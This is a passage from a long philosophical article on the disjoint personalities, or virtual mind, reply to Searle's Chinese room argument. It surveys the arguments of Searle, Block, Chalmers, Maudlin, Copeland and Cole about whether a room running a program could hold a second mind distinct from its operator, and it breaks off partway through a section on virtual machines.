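# The Disjoint Personalities Reply to the Chinese Room: Can a Room Have a Personality Distinct from Its Occupant's?

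## The Chinese room and the question of who understands

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about whether a computer can understand a language. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980, and it became one of the best-known arguments in recent philosophy. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook that lets him answer written Chinese questions as well as a native speaker. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that no computer understands a language merely because it runs a program.

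The disjoint personalities reply accepts everything Searle claimed about the man but disputes the conclusion. On this view, the man's work may create a second mind with its own beliefs, memories and character, and his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about what that mind understands. The personalities are called "disjoint" because the two minds exist at the same time but share no thoughts.

### The thought experiment

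Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, discussed software written at Yale by Roger Schank and his colleagues that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer that he did not, although the story never says so. Schank's programs could answer similar questions by drawing on stored information about restaurants. Searle did not object to weak AI, the view that such programs are useful research tools. He argued against strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program also explains how people understand it.

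To test strong AI, Searle imagines himself in the machine's place, locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody reading the answers could tell them from a native speaker's.

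The people outside also give the man in the room, the operator, stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. His English and Chinese answers seem equally good to a reader outside. But he understands the English words, while all he knows of the Chinese is that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle".

### The argument in steps

In steps close to those of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the reasoning runs:

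1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. The operator could run that program.
3. He would not come to understand Chinese by running it.
4. So strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep strong AI has to reject or rewrite one of them. The problem is that the phrase "anything that runs it" doesn't specify what should end up understanding Chinese. AI researchers were inconsistent about this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Schank credited his group's computer with understanding in the title of a 1978 paper but credited the program in the body.

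Searle defines the view he attacks as a claim about the computer, which "really is a mind" when it has the right program, so step 1 is fair to that view. But a defender of AI can switch to the almost as ambitious claim that whenever anything runs the program, something comes to understand Chinese. If this claim replaces step 1, the argument no longer works, because the operator's ignorance does not contradict it. Searle would have to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, which is a much stronger claim than that he doesn't.

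### The systems reply and the internalised room

Searle had already heard one answer of this kind when he presented the example to AI researchers, and he named it the systems reply. According to this reply, the operator is one part of a larger system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the working notes, and the system understands Chinese although the operator does not. In an ordinary computer, the operator's counterpart would be just the central processor, which carries out instructions. In 1948 Alan Turing described a similar arrangement, a "paper machine" for chess, in which a person follows a program written in plain language. The person can produce chess moves without knowing how to play, or even that the symbols stand for moves. If anything there is playing chess, the person together with the instructions and notes seems a better candidate than the person alone.

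Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rulebook and the stored symbols, does all the calculations in his head and perhaps even works outdoors. In this internalised room, the whole system is inside the man. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either, because it is now just a part of him.

The last step is open to doubt. Searle infers that because the man as a whole does not understand Chinese, no part of him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from the philosopher Jack Copeland, who points out that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one could not solve those equations themselves. A brain module may not "solve" equations in the sense that a student does, but the comparison still shows that Searle's inference needs its own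 argument. Searle considered and rejected the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language.

Searle also complained that the systems reply begs the question. It credits the system with understanding only because the system runs the right program and gives the right answers, and whether those are enough is the point in dispute. This complaint seems right against someone who asserts that the room contains a mind that understands Chinese, but it has much less force against someone who asserts only that Searle has not ruled one out.

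### Functionalism and identity

The expectation that rule-following could give rise to a mind comes mostly from functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief, a memory or a pain because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, not because of the material that plays the role. The usual comparison is a doorstop, which can be a wooden wedge, a brick or a heavy dictionary, as long as it keeps the door open.

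Material still matters a little in such cases. Maudlin observes in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) that a photon cannot be a mousetrap, because a mousetrap has to be able to hold a mouse. Computational functionalism, which identifies the relevant role with a role in information processing, removes most of these limits. A computation has no physical job like holding a mouse, but it needs enough distinguishable states, connected so that each leads to the next in the right way and would have led elsewhere had the input been different. Neurons, transistors, or a man with a great many cards could meet these requirements.

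The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares functionalism with rival views of what thought requires. Behaviourists hold that acting intelligently is enough, while functionalists also require that the right procedures produce the behaviour. Others require the right brain processes or the right conscious experience. If Searle's example works, it counts against both behaviourism and functionalism, because the operator can produce the right behaviour by following any procedure and still not understand. But functionalism does not imply that a mind belongs to whoever carries out the procedure, and the disjoint personalities reply denies this further assumption.

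Two minds are distinct if they are not numerically identical, that is, not one and the same thing. Numerical identity differs from exact likeness. Two copies of a newspaper are still two things even if they match word for word. A copy you leave on the train is still the same copy when a cleaner picks it up later, even if it has been crumpled.

Much of this debate relies on the rule that identical things share all their properties. If *a* is *b*, then whatever is true of *a* at a given time is true of *b* at that time. For example, if your umbrella has a wooden handle and the umbrella at the lost-property counter has a plastic one, the umbrella at the counter isn't yours.

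The same test applies to the room. If someone there understands Chinese and the operator does not, that someone is not the operator. Searle's opponents don't need to argue for the difference, since Searle himself supplies it in step 3 of his argument. But the test can only distinguish two minds if both exist, and it gives no reason to believe that the second one does.

### Where the reply comes from

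*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Searle's article with 27 commentaries, and the idea of a second mind appears in several of them. Maudlin later collected three of these, including Robert Wilensky's and Marvin Minsky's. Wilensky accused Searle of equating the experiences of one system with those of the system that implements it, meaning the system whose activity makes the first one exist and run. Minsky pictured a mind split so that one part merely does "causal housekeeping" for the other. He supposed that each part would have its own experiences, perhaps on different time scales.

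Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, at the University of Sussex, compared the case to multiple personality. But the symbol-shuffling in the room as Searle described it seemed to them too cut off from motives, beliefs and decisions to amount to understanding. They expected a hidden set of mental processes only if the operator faithfully carried out a far richer program that included all of these.

The computer scientist John McCarthy borrowed the characters in his version of the reply from Robert Louis Stevenson. In what appears to be a draft of his own commentary, McCarthy (1980) contended that Mr Hyde does not understand Chinese but that Dr Jekyll does, provided he meets certain other conditions for understanding. Stevenson's pair seem to take turns with one body, but McCarthy noted that in the room, one personality interprets a program that specifies the other. To interpret a program is to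 read its instructions and carry them out.

McCarthy (1990) returned to the point a decade later in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*. He used the internalised room, called the man's usual personality Man1 and the personality of the process he carries out Man2, and wrote that "Man2 knows Chinese and Man1 doesn't." He thought there was nothing exotic about this, since computers run one program inside another all the time. That is true of programs, but whether it carries over to minds depends on whether running the right program is enough for having a mind, which Searle denies. McCarthy presented his argument as a defence of the systems reply, so he evidently saw no need to give it a separate name.

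Maudlin's treatment is the most careful of these. He writes that Searle "simply presupposes" that any understanding that arises from shuffling the cards must belong to the same self as the brain activity of the man who shuffles them. Maudlin asks us to consider a toothache instead of understanding. If someone claims that running a certain program always creates the experience of toothache, and a man runs that program by hand, nobody expects his tooth to start hurting. If the claim is true, the toothache exists but is not part of the man's consciousness, because his consciousness comes from the activity of his neurons and the toothache comes from the pattern in the cards. The two need not belong to one self. Maudlin concludes that Searle has not excluded "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

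Maudlin argues in the rest of his article that no acceptable computational theory of consciousness is possible, so he is not defending strong AI here. He objects only that the Chinese room does not prove such a theory impossible.

The label "disjoint personalities" is adapted from his wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the view as the Virtual Mind Reply and separates it from the systems reply. Defenders of the Virtual Mind Reply hold that the running system may create a new mind, distinct from both the system and the operator, whereas defenders of the systems reply attribute understanding to the whole system.

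### Whose answers are they?

Schank's questions are all in the third person and about what happened in a restaurant, so it is easy to overlook that the room might have a character. Searle, however, meant his conclusion to cover any program, including one that could pass an unrestricted Turing test, in which a judge may ask about anything to try to tell the machine from a human being. The philosopher David Cole, who calls the mind in question a virtual person, saw what follows when the judge asks things people ordinarily ask each other, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", or where the other lives and what they think of Mao.

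Suppose the operator is a Californian, six feet tall, who had toast this morning. The slips of paper he pushes under the door might give, in Chinese, a height of five feet four, a flat in Chengdu and a breakfast of rice porridge. He is not lying, since he has no idea that he is being asked anything. The answers would be the same if he had skipped breakfast, because their content is determined by the program and its stored information, not by his memories or opinions. Cole allows that one of his traits does matter, his industriousness, because without it there would be no answers. So if the answers express anyone's beliefs, memories and character, they express the Chinese speaker's, not the operator's.

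Cole claims only that if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, the mind that understands is not the operator's. Someone who thinks the program creates no understanding can accept this. Differences in personal details don't show that a second mind exists. A character in a novel can differ from the novelist in height and in what they eat for breakfast, yet nobody concludes that the character thinks. The room's answer about breakfast is also false of everyone and everything there, because nothing in the room ate porridge.

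### Three separate questions

Searle denies that there is a second mind in the room. Well-chosen answers to the personal questions cannot refute him, since they might come from a process that understands nothing. Anyone who claims there is a second mind needs a positive reason, such as functionalism, and has to defend it.

If there is a second mind in the room, whether it is distinct from the operator and whether it is distinct from the system are separate questions. It is distinct from the operator, because he knows no Chinese. The system is harder to rule out, because nobody has shown that a whole made up of a man, a rulebook and a heap of notes cannot itself understand. A defender of the systems reply thinks the system does understand, so a defender of disjoint personalities has to find some property that the second mind has and the system lacks, or the other way round.

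When the operator puts down his pencil, the conversation stops, and presumably so does any thinking that went with it. That does not make the Chinese speaker and the operator the same thing, just as a song is not the singer even though it ends when the singer stops. But it does raise the question of how closely the Chinese speaker is tied to the operator and the system. Philosophers often blur this question by writing of "the symbol manipulator", which can mean the operator, his activity or the whole system. The Chinese speaker's character might be able to vary while the operator himself stays exactly the same, but only if what he does or what the rulebook contains also changes.

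## The view that the room contains a second mind

Philosophers who think the room may contain a second mind usually begin with the logical objection that Searle draws a conclusion about the whole system from evidence about the operator, who is only part of it. A whole can have properties that one of its parts lacks, and something that a part implements can also have properties that the part lacks.

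### From the operator to the system

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland argues that the occupant's not understanding Chinese doesn't show that the room doesn't understand it, just as the fact that Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea doesn't show that his company hasn't. Ned Block gives a similar example about selling uranium to North Korea in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*.

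Copeland claims only that Searle's inference fails, not that the system understands Chinese. He thinks a system running Schank's program doesn't understand it. In a later paper (2002) he called his objection the "logical reply" to distinguish it from the systems reply, whose defenders say the system does understand. Block makes the same distinction within the systems reply, separating its negative component, that Searle's inference has a gap, from its positive component, that the whole system understands Chinese.

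In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, the computer scientist Robert Damper doubts that Copeland's distinction achieves much. He argues that if the systems reply says only that understanding could reside in the whole system, it already includes the logical reply. This objection is mostly about labels, since the claim that the system could understand and the claim that it does need different support, whatever we call them. Damper also objects that companies are unlike rooms because company law creates them to act on people's behalf. But a counterexample to a form of inference needs only a true premise and a false conclusion, so a company doesn't have to resemble the room in any other way.

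Searle imagines the man internalising the whole room, so that the system becomes part of him. The man still does not understand Chinese, but to conclude that the system does not understand it either, Searle must assume that when a person cannot do something, no part of him can do it. Copeland calls this assumption the Part-Of principle.

In Copeland's counterexample, fanatical AI researchers kidnap a man, strap him to a couch in a cellar, and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without impairing his faculties. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The researchers type in formulas, and the proofs appear on a screen. The man understands none of what he sees, yet a part of him can prove theorems that he can't.

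Searle treats the operator's denial that he understands Chinese as decisive. If Searle claimed that the man can now prove theorems without knowing it, he would have to disregard the man's denial that he can.

Searle could more promisingly restrict the principle to understanding: no part of a person can understand something the whole person doesn't, even if parts can have other abilities the person lacks. Copeland points out that Searle elsewhere accepts that his brain understands English, so he can't object to a part that understands. Still, when Searle's brain understands English, so does Searle. And a critic can say that the patch of cortex in the cellar produces proofs but understands nothing. So neither example clearly shows a part understanding something the whole person doesn't. But Searle needs a reason to think this is impossible, and Copeland finds none in Searle's writing.

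### A program for a whole speaker

Block bases his claim that something in the room understands Chinese on the program. A gap in Searle's argument is no evidence for that claim. In Block's version of the story, the rulebook describes the symbol processing in the head of an actual Chinese speaker. The operator sees the number 17 on a blackboard, takes book 17 from the library and looks up the characters that have just come in. Depending on those characters and on what is written on his scratch pad, he follows the book's instructions for changing the pad, writing on the outgoing slip and putting the next number on the blackboard. If thinking is symbol processing of this kind, the room does what the Chinese speaker's head does when she thinks.

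Block doesn't believe good answers are enough, however much character they have. In the same chapter he imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to anything a judge could type at each point of an hour-long conversation. The programmers write the replies in the style of his Aunt Bubbles. Asked to explain general relativity, she might tell the judge to ask her nephew, the professor. The replies express a personality as consistent as any in the Chinese room. But Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a jukebox", because it only finds and plays back lines the programmers had already written.

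For Block, the case for a second mind depends on how the room produces its answers. He writes that we will believe in the Chinese system to the extent that we find the symbol-manipulation theory of mind "plausible as an empirical theory". Someone who rejects that theory can accept everything he says about Searle's logic and still think the room contains one mind.

### A nine-to-five job

Searle tried to eliminate the system by having the operator memorise it. Block replies that this only makes the system harder to see. A computer contains many chips besides its central processor, and nobody expects the processor to understand Chinese by itself. In the original room, the library, the scratch pad and the blackboard correspond to those other chips. Once the operator has memorised them, an onlooker sees only a man, but the other components "are not gone", Block writes. The operator used to copy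 symbols from one piece of scratch paper to another, and now he copies them between the mental equivalents. He still does the processor's work, but he also simulates the rest of the machine. If the system understood Chinese when it filled a room, memorising it gives us no reason to think it has stopped.

Block describes the result as an English system that implements a Chinese system, and writes that "your body houses two genuinely distinct intelligent systems". The operator is aware of the English system's thoughts, such as which instruction comes next, but not of the Chinese system's.

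Block illustrates the division of labour by describing the simulation as a job. You come in on Monday morning and follow the program until five o'clock. The work takes all your concentration, so you don't try to guess what people are saying to you and only work out what response the program requires. During working hours you react to everything by following the program, apart from an occasional glance at your watch. Block compares the glances to the noise and heat that a computer gives off, which come from its hardware and not its program.

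If someone speaks to you in English during those hours, you answer as the Chinese speaker whom the program describes. You ask them in Chinese to speak Chinese, or you say "No speak English" with bad pronunciation. The Chinese speaker once memorised that phrase, and you may not even recognise it as English when you say it. If someone speaks Chinese to you after you stop work at five, you react like any other English speaker who knows no Chinese.

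The Chinese system depends on the English system more than the English system depends on it. If you decide to quit and become a magician, the Chinese system disappears. If the Chinese system decides to become a magician, he makes plans that he would express in Chinese, but when you go home at five, his plans are suspended until you come back to work. Even if he sets off for the airport to catch a flight to China, you can quit on the way. This is why Block says that the English system implements the Chinese one and not the other way round.

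Block's operator differs from an actor, who also spends part of the day behaving as someone else but whom we don't usually credit with a second mind. An actor understands his lines and uses his own knowledge of people to decide how the character would react, and the operator can do neither.

Searle had already rejected the idea of two subsystems in one man, in a passage that *Block's Reply*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, presents in dialogue with Block's text. He objected that the two are "not even remotely alike", since the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. On Block's account, though, the operator knows about squiggles, and the Chinese system, if it thinks at all, thinks about hamburgers. Searle's description of what the Chinese system knows is therefore correct only if there is no second mind,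 which is the point in dispute. Block adds that the operator's unawareness of any thoughts in the Chinese system doesn't show that it has none, since in real cases of multiple personality one personality is often unaware of the others.

Block sympathises with Searle on one point. He doubts that there is anything it is like to be the Chinese system, because consciousness may depend more on how something implements symbol processing than on the processing itself. Searle holds that only a conscious being can have thoughts about things. If Searle is right and the Chinese system is not conscious, it has no thoughts.

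### Implementing a mind and being one

Searle tests a theory of mind by imagining himself doing what the theory says creates understanding. John Haugeland, in a 2002 essay that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, objected that when Searle imagines consciously carrying out the operations that are supposed to "implement another mind", he learns nothing about what it would be like to be that other mind.

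Cole had made a similar point in 1984 by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would be aware of neurotransmitters pouring over them and of releasing some onto their neighbours. They would mistakenly think it implausible that this activity produced someone who understood English.

Margaret Boden (1988) argued that Searle confuses levels of description. In her view, people, rather than their brains, see bean sprouts or understand English, and the brain is the causal basis of these abilities. She was discussing a version of the story in which Searle sits inside a robot and does the work of its brain. She says that crediting this pseudo-brain with understanding is a category mistake, like treating the brain as the bearer of intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also observed that a computer's processor, unlike the operator, is not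 a conscious agent. Readers of Searle's story naturally take the operator's point of view because the story gives them no other.

Boden's point is unlikely to persuade Searle, who was willing to say that his brain understands English. Even if he accepted it, he could say that the robot as a whole doesn't understand anything either. Haugeland and Boden explain why we shouldn't look to the operator for an understanding of Chinese, but neither shows that anything else understands it.

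### From neurons to a single demon

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), tries to supply a reason to believe in the second mind that doesn't start from the room. He thinks the debate over the systems reply has reached an impasse, with one side saying that the system is conscious and the other side finding this ridiculous. So he begins with something that everyone agrees is conscious and changes it little by little into the Chinese room:

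1. Start with an ordinary Chinese speaker who is looking at a juicy red apple.
2. Replace one of her neurons with a tiny agent, a "demon". The demon receives signals from the neighbouring neurons, works out what the missing neuron would have done and passes on the same signals. Repeat this until the skull contains billions of demons and no neurons.
3. Merge two neighbouring demons into one, who does both jobs and keeps a record of each neuron's state on a slip of paper. Continue until a single demon dashes around among billions of slips, each lying where its neuron used to be.
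4. Let this demon gradually memorise the rules and the slips, until everything is in his head.

Step 3 ends with Searle's original room, and step 4 with the internalised room. According to Chalmers, the functional organisation never changes. To describe this organisation, he uses a list with one entry for each neuron, together with rules that determine how every entry changes. If *S<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the state of neuron *i* at time *t*, there are *n* neurons, and *I*(*t*) is the input from the senses, each rule has the form

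*S<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = *f<sub>i</sub>*(*S*<sub>1</sub>(*t*), …, *S<sub>n</sub>*(*t*), *I*(*t*)).

Neurons, demons or slips of paper can hold the entries. Whichever holds them, a change in one entry causes the same changes in the others.

If the system at the end has no experience of red, the experience must have disappeared along the way. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron, or merging one pair of demons, was enough to end a mind. If it faded gradually, there was a stage at which the apple looked only faintly red to her. But her functional organisation had not changed, so she still said that it was bright red and noticed nothing wrong.

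In Chalmers's second argument, a circuit made of demons sits beside one of the speaker's neural circuits, and a switch alternates between them. If the two circuits produced different experiences, her experience would change every time the switch moved, and she could never notice. He finds both results implausible. He thinks it is much more likely that the experience stays the same throughout, so that the slips and the demon together have an experience of red and of understanding Chinese.

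The demon is conscious too, but Chalmers regards this as irrelevant. He calls the demon a "causal facilitator" whose job a simple look-up table could do. He describes the internalised room as a case of "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". This is the disjoint personalities reply, but Chalmers also gives an argument that the second mind exists.

A critic has to find a step at which the speaker's mind could vanish. Critics who agree with Searle that the brain's biology matters, or who share Block's suspicion about implementation, will naturally choose step 2. They can accept that the speaker's experience fades. Chalmers does not claim that this is logically impossible, and he allows that any computation or brain process could conceivably occur without consciousness. But these critics must then accept that the speaker could lose her inner life neuron by neuron without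 her or anyone else being able to tell.

The critic might also deny that step 2 can begin. Chalmers assumes that a finite number of parts, each with a finite number of relevant states, can capture the organisation of the brain. If neurons depend on continuous quantities, or on changes that no computer could calculate, a demon with a rulebook can't do a neuron's job.

Step 3 replaces billions of workers who act at the same time with a single demon who does all their work in sequence. If there were ten billion slips and he took one second over each, he would need more than three hundred years to update them all once, and the apple would rot before the speaker saw it. Chalmers doesn't think speed matters, but a critic could turn to *Fast Thinking* (1987) by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. It doesn't discuss this argument, but it compares two machines that run the same program, one of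 them about a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, so it has causal powers that the slow one lacks.

This is a good objection to the claim that the room could stand in for a person in daily life, but a weaker one to the claim that the room contains a mind. Dennett himself says that in a universe where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. Chalmers could also imagine a faster demon.

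Step 4 raises a different problem, because once the demon has memorised the slips, the states that make up the Chinese speaker's thoughts are also among the demon's memories. A critic could say that these states now belong to the demon, leaving nothing to make up a second mind. Chalmers answers that the Chinese experiences depend on the causal relations between billions of locations in the demon's memory, while the demon's own experiences arise from a quite different organisation. The two minds can therefore share material without sharing thoughts. For example, the demon may remember what is on slip number 4,017, but that memory isn't a thought about an apple.

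Finally, the critic can argue backwards from the end of the series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He found it very implausible that their work could bring about a disembodied understanding that made no difference to anyone's own consciousness. If he is right, experience must have been lost somewhere along the series. This answer is consistent, but such a loss is also implausible.

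The argument concerns only a program that copies a living person's brain neuron by neuron. It gives no support to the idea that Schank's restaurant programs, or any program that merely passes the Turing test, would create a mind. Chalmers calls the brain simulation "the thin end of the wedge". If even one program can produce a second mind in the room, Searle can't rule out the others on principle, though which others would do so remains open.

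### A system or a new entity

These authors give different accounts of what the second mind would be. Block first attributes the understanding to the whole system, which is the man together with the program, the blackboard, the paper and the doors. This answer is awkward for the internalised room, because the man is then the whole system and he understands no Chinese. For that case, Block speaks of a Chinese system that the man implements. The man is part of the first system but brings about the second through his activity.

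Chalmers also attributes the experiences to a system, but for him the activity among the slips is what matters, and the demon is replaceable. Haugeland says the implemented mind would understand. Damper quotes Dennett's 1980 commentary on Searle, which suggests that the internalised room might contain two people in one body, or that the English speaker might have "been engulfed within another person" who understands Chinese. Copeland doesn't have to choose among these views, because he never claims there is a second mind.

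The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Block and Chalmers among those who have "apparently endorsed" versions of the Virtual Mind Reply, on which the running system creates a new mind distinct from itself. Yet both still use the word "system" for the thing that thinks. They could mean a pattern of activity, which would bring them close to that reply, or the physical things that carry out the activity, which would not.

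If the Chinese speaker is the physical system, she weighs as much as the operator and his library, and she is wrong to believe that she is five feet four. If she is something the system produces, she needn't have its weight or size, and one system might produce several people like her. Cole argues for this last possibility using the example of a room that answers in both Chinese and Korean.

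## Cole's argument from a room that speaks Chinese and Korean

David Cole agrees with Searle more than most of Searle's critics do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity* (*Synthese*, 1991), he accepts that no computer will ever understand a natural language. But he thinks a computer could create a virtual person who does. This person would be distinct from the computer, although it would exist only because of what the computer does. Cole's argument is about identity, and he leaves aside what it takes to understand a language.

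### The Kornese room

Cole imagines an operator whose program can hold conversations in both Chinese and Korean. The program has a separate set of rules and a separate database for each language, and no information passes between the two halves. Rapaport, a computer scientist whose group at Buffalo was designing programs to model a single speaker, commented on a draft of Cole's paper. His *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons* (1990) describes how a programmer might build Cole's program. It would check which language has come in and jump to a Chinese or a Korean grammar. The two branches would share only their starting point, and each would add what it learns to its own store of knowledge.

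Cole calls this the Kornese room. The operator can't read either script and might take everything that comes under the door for one language. People who write in Chinese seem to be corresponding with a witty woman of seventy-two, and people who write in Korean with a dull young man who hates China. If asked, he says he doesn't know any Chinese, and she says she doesn't know any Korean.

### The proof line by line

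Rapaport reconstructs Cole's argument in six lines. Let *C* be the Chinese speaker, *K* the Korean speaker and *O* the operator.

1. *C* ≠ *K*. The two speakers are not the same person. (Premise)
2. *C* = *O* if and only if *K* = *O*. The operator is the Chinese speaker just in case he is also the Korean speaker. (Premise)
3. Either *C* = *O* and *K* = *O*, or *C* ≠ *O* and *K* ≠ *O*. (From 2)
4. It is not the case that *C* = *O* and *K* = *O*. (From 1, by the transitivity of identity)
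5. *C* ≠ *O* and *K* ≠ *O*. (From 3 and 4)
6. *C* ≠ *O*. (From 5)

The operator could be both speakers, only the Chinese one, only the Korean one, or neither. Line 2 excludes the cases in which he is just one of them, so line 3 leaves "both" and "neither". Line 4 excludes "both". Line 5 concludes that he is neither speaker, and line 6 that he is not the Chinese speaker.

Line 4 relies on the transitivity of identity, which means that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. If Currer Bell is Charlotte Brontë, and Charlotte Brontë is the author of *Jane Eyre*, then Currer Bell is the author of *Jane Eyre*. Similarly, if the Chinese speaker is the operator and the operator is the Korean speaker, then the Chinese speaker is the Korean speaker, which contradicts line 1. Many other relations don't work like this. Two gardeners don't become one person because they have the same employer.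 Rapaport accepts that Cole's conclusion follows from his premises but calls the proof unsound, because he thinks the operator implements the speakers and that implementation is not identity.

The proof gives no reason to believe that either speaker exists. A typesetter who can't read English might set one story about Sherlock Holmes and another about Hercule Poirot. Holmes is not Poirot, so the typesetter can't be both, and since there is no more reason to identify him with one than with the other, he is neither. This is true even though neither detective exists. Cole's proof therefore shows only that the Chinese speaker, if there is one, is not the operator. Rapaport makes a similar point when he says that the Korean and Chinese answers come from at most two minds, since Cole hasn't argued here that anything understands either language.

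### Two characters or two minds

The speakers' ages and opinions make the example vivid, but they don't establish that there are two minds. Perhaps nothing in the room is seventy-two years old, so the difference between the speakers has to lie in what they believe, remember and want. One person can also present several characters. The Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa wrote poems as Álvaro de Campos, a naval engineer, and as Ricardo Reis, a doctor, and gave each a distinct biography, style and outlook. Someone who knew only the poems and the biographies would have had good evidence for the false conclusion that there were two poets.

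Pessoa knew what he had written under both names and drew on the same memory for both. But in the Kornese room, no information passes between the speakers, so nothing the Korean speaker learns ever affects a Chinese answer. The operator handles both sets of papers, but he can't read them, so he can't pass information from one speaker to the other. Rapaport says that under these conditions there would be two minds "for all practical purposes". If the two databases shared visual information, however, he thinks the system would very probably work out what was happening and should eventually realise that it understood both languages.

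This separation would matter even if the two characters were exactly alike. Suppose the operator runs two copies of the Chinese program, each with its own database, and both claim to be the same witty woman. You tell one of them that your cat has died, and she offers her condolences. A week later the other asks how the cat is. If there are minds behind these answers, there are two of them, however similar they were at the start. Cole's argument would therefore work without the dull young man, as long as the databases were separate.

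### Equal grounds for two identities

The premise that the operator is the Chinese speaker if and only if he is the Korean speaker is harder to defend. Cole relies on the symmetry of the case. The operator does the same kind of work for both speakers, knows neither language and contributes none of his own opinions to either conversation, so we have no better grounds for identifying him with one speaker than with the other.

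But equally good evidence for two claims doesn't show that they are both true or both false. Suppose two black suitcases that look exactly alike come round on an airport carousel, and you know you brought only one. You have equal reason to think each is yours. They can't both be yours, but it doesn't follow that neither is.

A further fact would settle the matter with the suitcases, because only one of them contains your clothes. In the Kornese room, Cole has already told us everything that seems relevant, and the operator is related to both speakers in exactly the same way. Cole's premise is more plausible as a claim about what would make the identities true than as a claim about our evidence for them. Anything that could make the operator the Chinese speaker has an exact Korean counterpart, which would make him the Korean speaker too.

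Someone who believes in souls could still reject this by saying that the operator's soul has the Chinese thoughts and not the Korean ones, although nothing else distinguishes the two cases. But nobody could ever tell whether this was true. Perry (1978), in *A Dialogue on Personal Identity and Immortality*, has a dying philosophy teacher, Gretchen Weirob, raise this problem with a chaplain who thinks that people are immaterial souls. For all he knows, she says, a new but psychologically similar soul might take over her body every minute. In the Kornese room, even the operator would not know which speaker's thoughts were his.

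The symmetry could also fail if the operator happened to be a dull young man who hates China, since he would then resemble the Korean speaker much more than the Chinese one. But that resemblance wouldn't make him the Korean speaker. His dislike of China has no influence on the Korean answers, which would be just as rude about the country if he loved it.

Even without this premise, Cole can draw a weaker conclusion. The operator can't be two people, so if both speakers exist, at least one of them is not the operator. Asking the operator then wouldn't tell us what that speaker understands. This blocks Searle's inference for one of the two languages, although it doesn't tell us which.

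### Taking the Korean rules away

Searle's original room had no Korean in it. To apply his own conclusion to that room, Cole has to assume that the presence of a Korean speaker doesn't affect whether the operator is the Chinese speaker.

This assumption resembles one that Perry's characters dispute. Weirob considers whether she could survive her death if God created someone in heaven with her memories. She objects that God could just as well create two such people, and they couldn't both be Weirob because then they would be each other. Line 4 of Cole's proof uses the same reasoning. Weirob's former student Dave Cohen suggests that she would survive only if God created exactly one such person. Weirob calls this theory "memory plus lack of competition" and complains that it makes the heavenly person's identity depend on "things wholly extrinsic to her". She asks how doubling a good deed could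 make it worthless. Cohen admits that his proposal is ad hoc but points out that she hasn't found a contradiction in it.

A critic of Cole could similarly say that the operator is the Chinese speaker only while the room has no other speaker, and so stops being the Chinese speaker when the Korean rules arrive. Suppose they arrive while the Chinese speaker is halfway through a joke. The Chinese rules don't change, and the joke ends as it would have anyway. Yet this view implies that the operator began the joke and someone else finished it.

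This seems even less plausible than Cohen's theory. Cohen was asking whether a later person is the same as an earlier one, but the operator and the Chinese speaker are in the room at the same time. If they are one thing, a delivery can't turn them into two. The critic has to say that the courier's arrival brought a new Chinese speaker into existence, with all the memories of the old one, and that nobody talking to her could have noticed. It is simpler to accept that the Korean rules make no difference to whether she is the operator, so if she isn't the operator when they are on the shelf, she isn't when they are gone either.

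Cole also gives a version without Korean in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the Chinese room. People outside the room send in questions in English as well as Chinese. The operator answers the English ones about himself, while the Chinese answers describe someone with a different history and different knowledge of the world. This version is closer to Searle's example but lacks the symmetry of the Korean one. The operator reads the English questions and remembers his own life when he answers them, so we have much better grounds for identifying him with the English speaker. The argument has to rely on differences between him and the Chinese speaker, and the clearest of these is that he doesn't know Chinese. It won't persuade a critic who thinks he knows Chinese without realising it. The Kornese proof avoids this dispute because neither of its premises is about what the operator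 understands.

### A Z80 inside an 8088

If the Chinese speaker is not the operator, Cole has to explain how the two are related. He takes his explanation from computing, where engineers routinely use one machine to create another.

Rapaport explains the idea using a textbook by Andrew Tanenbaum. Every computer has a machine language, the set of instructions its circuits can carry out directly. Conversely, every programming language defines a possible machine that could carry out programs in that language directly. Nobody has to build this machine, because an existing computer can run software that translates each of the machine's instructions into several of the computer's own. Programmers can then write for the machine as if it existed. Computer scientists call it a virtual machine. One virtual machine can run on another. For example, Rapaport's group built a model speaker called CASSIE,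 which ran on a reasoning system called SNePS. SNePS ran on the programming language Lisp, and on one of the group's computers Lisp ran on another language, C.

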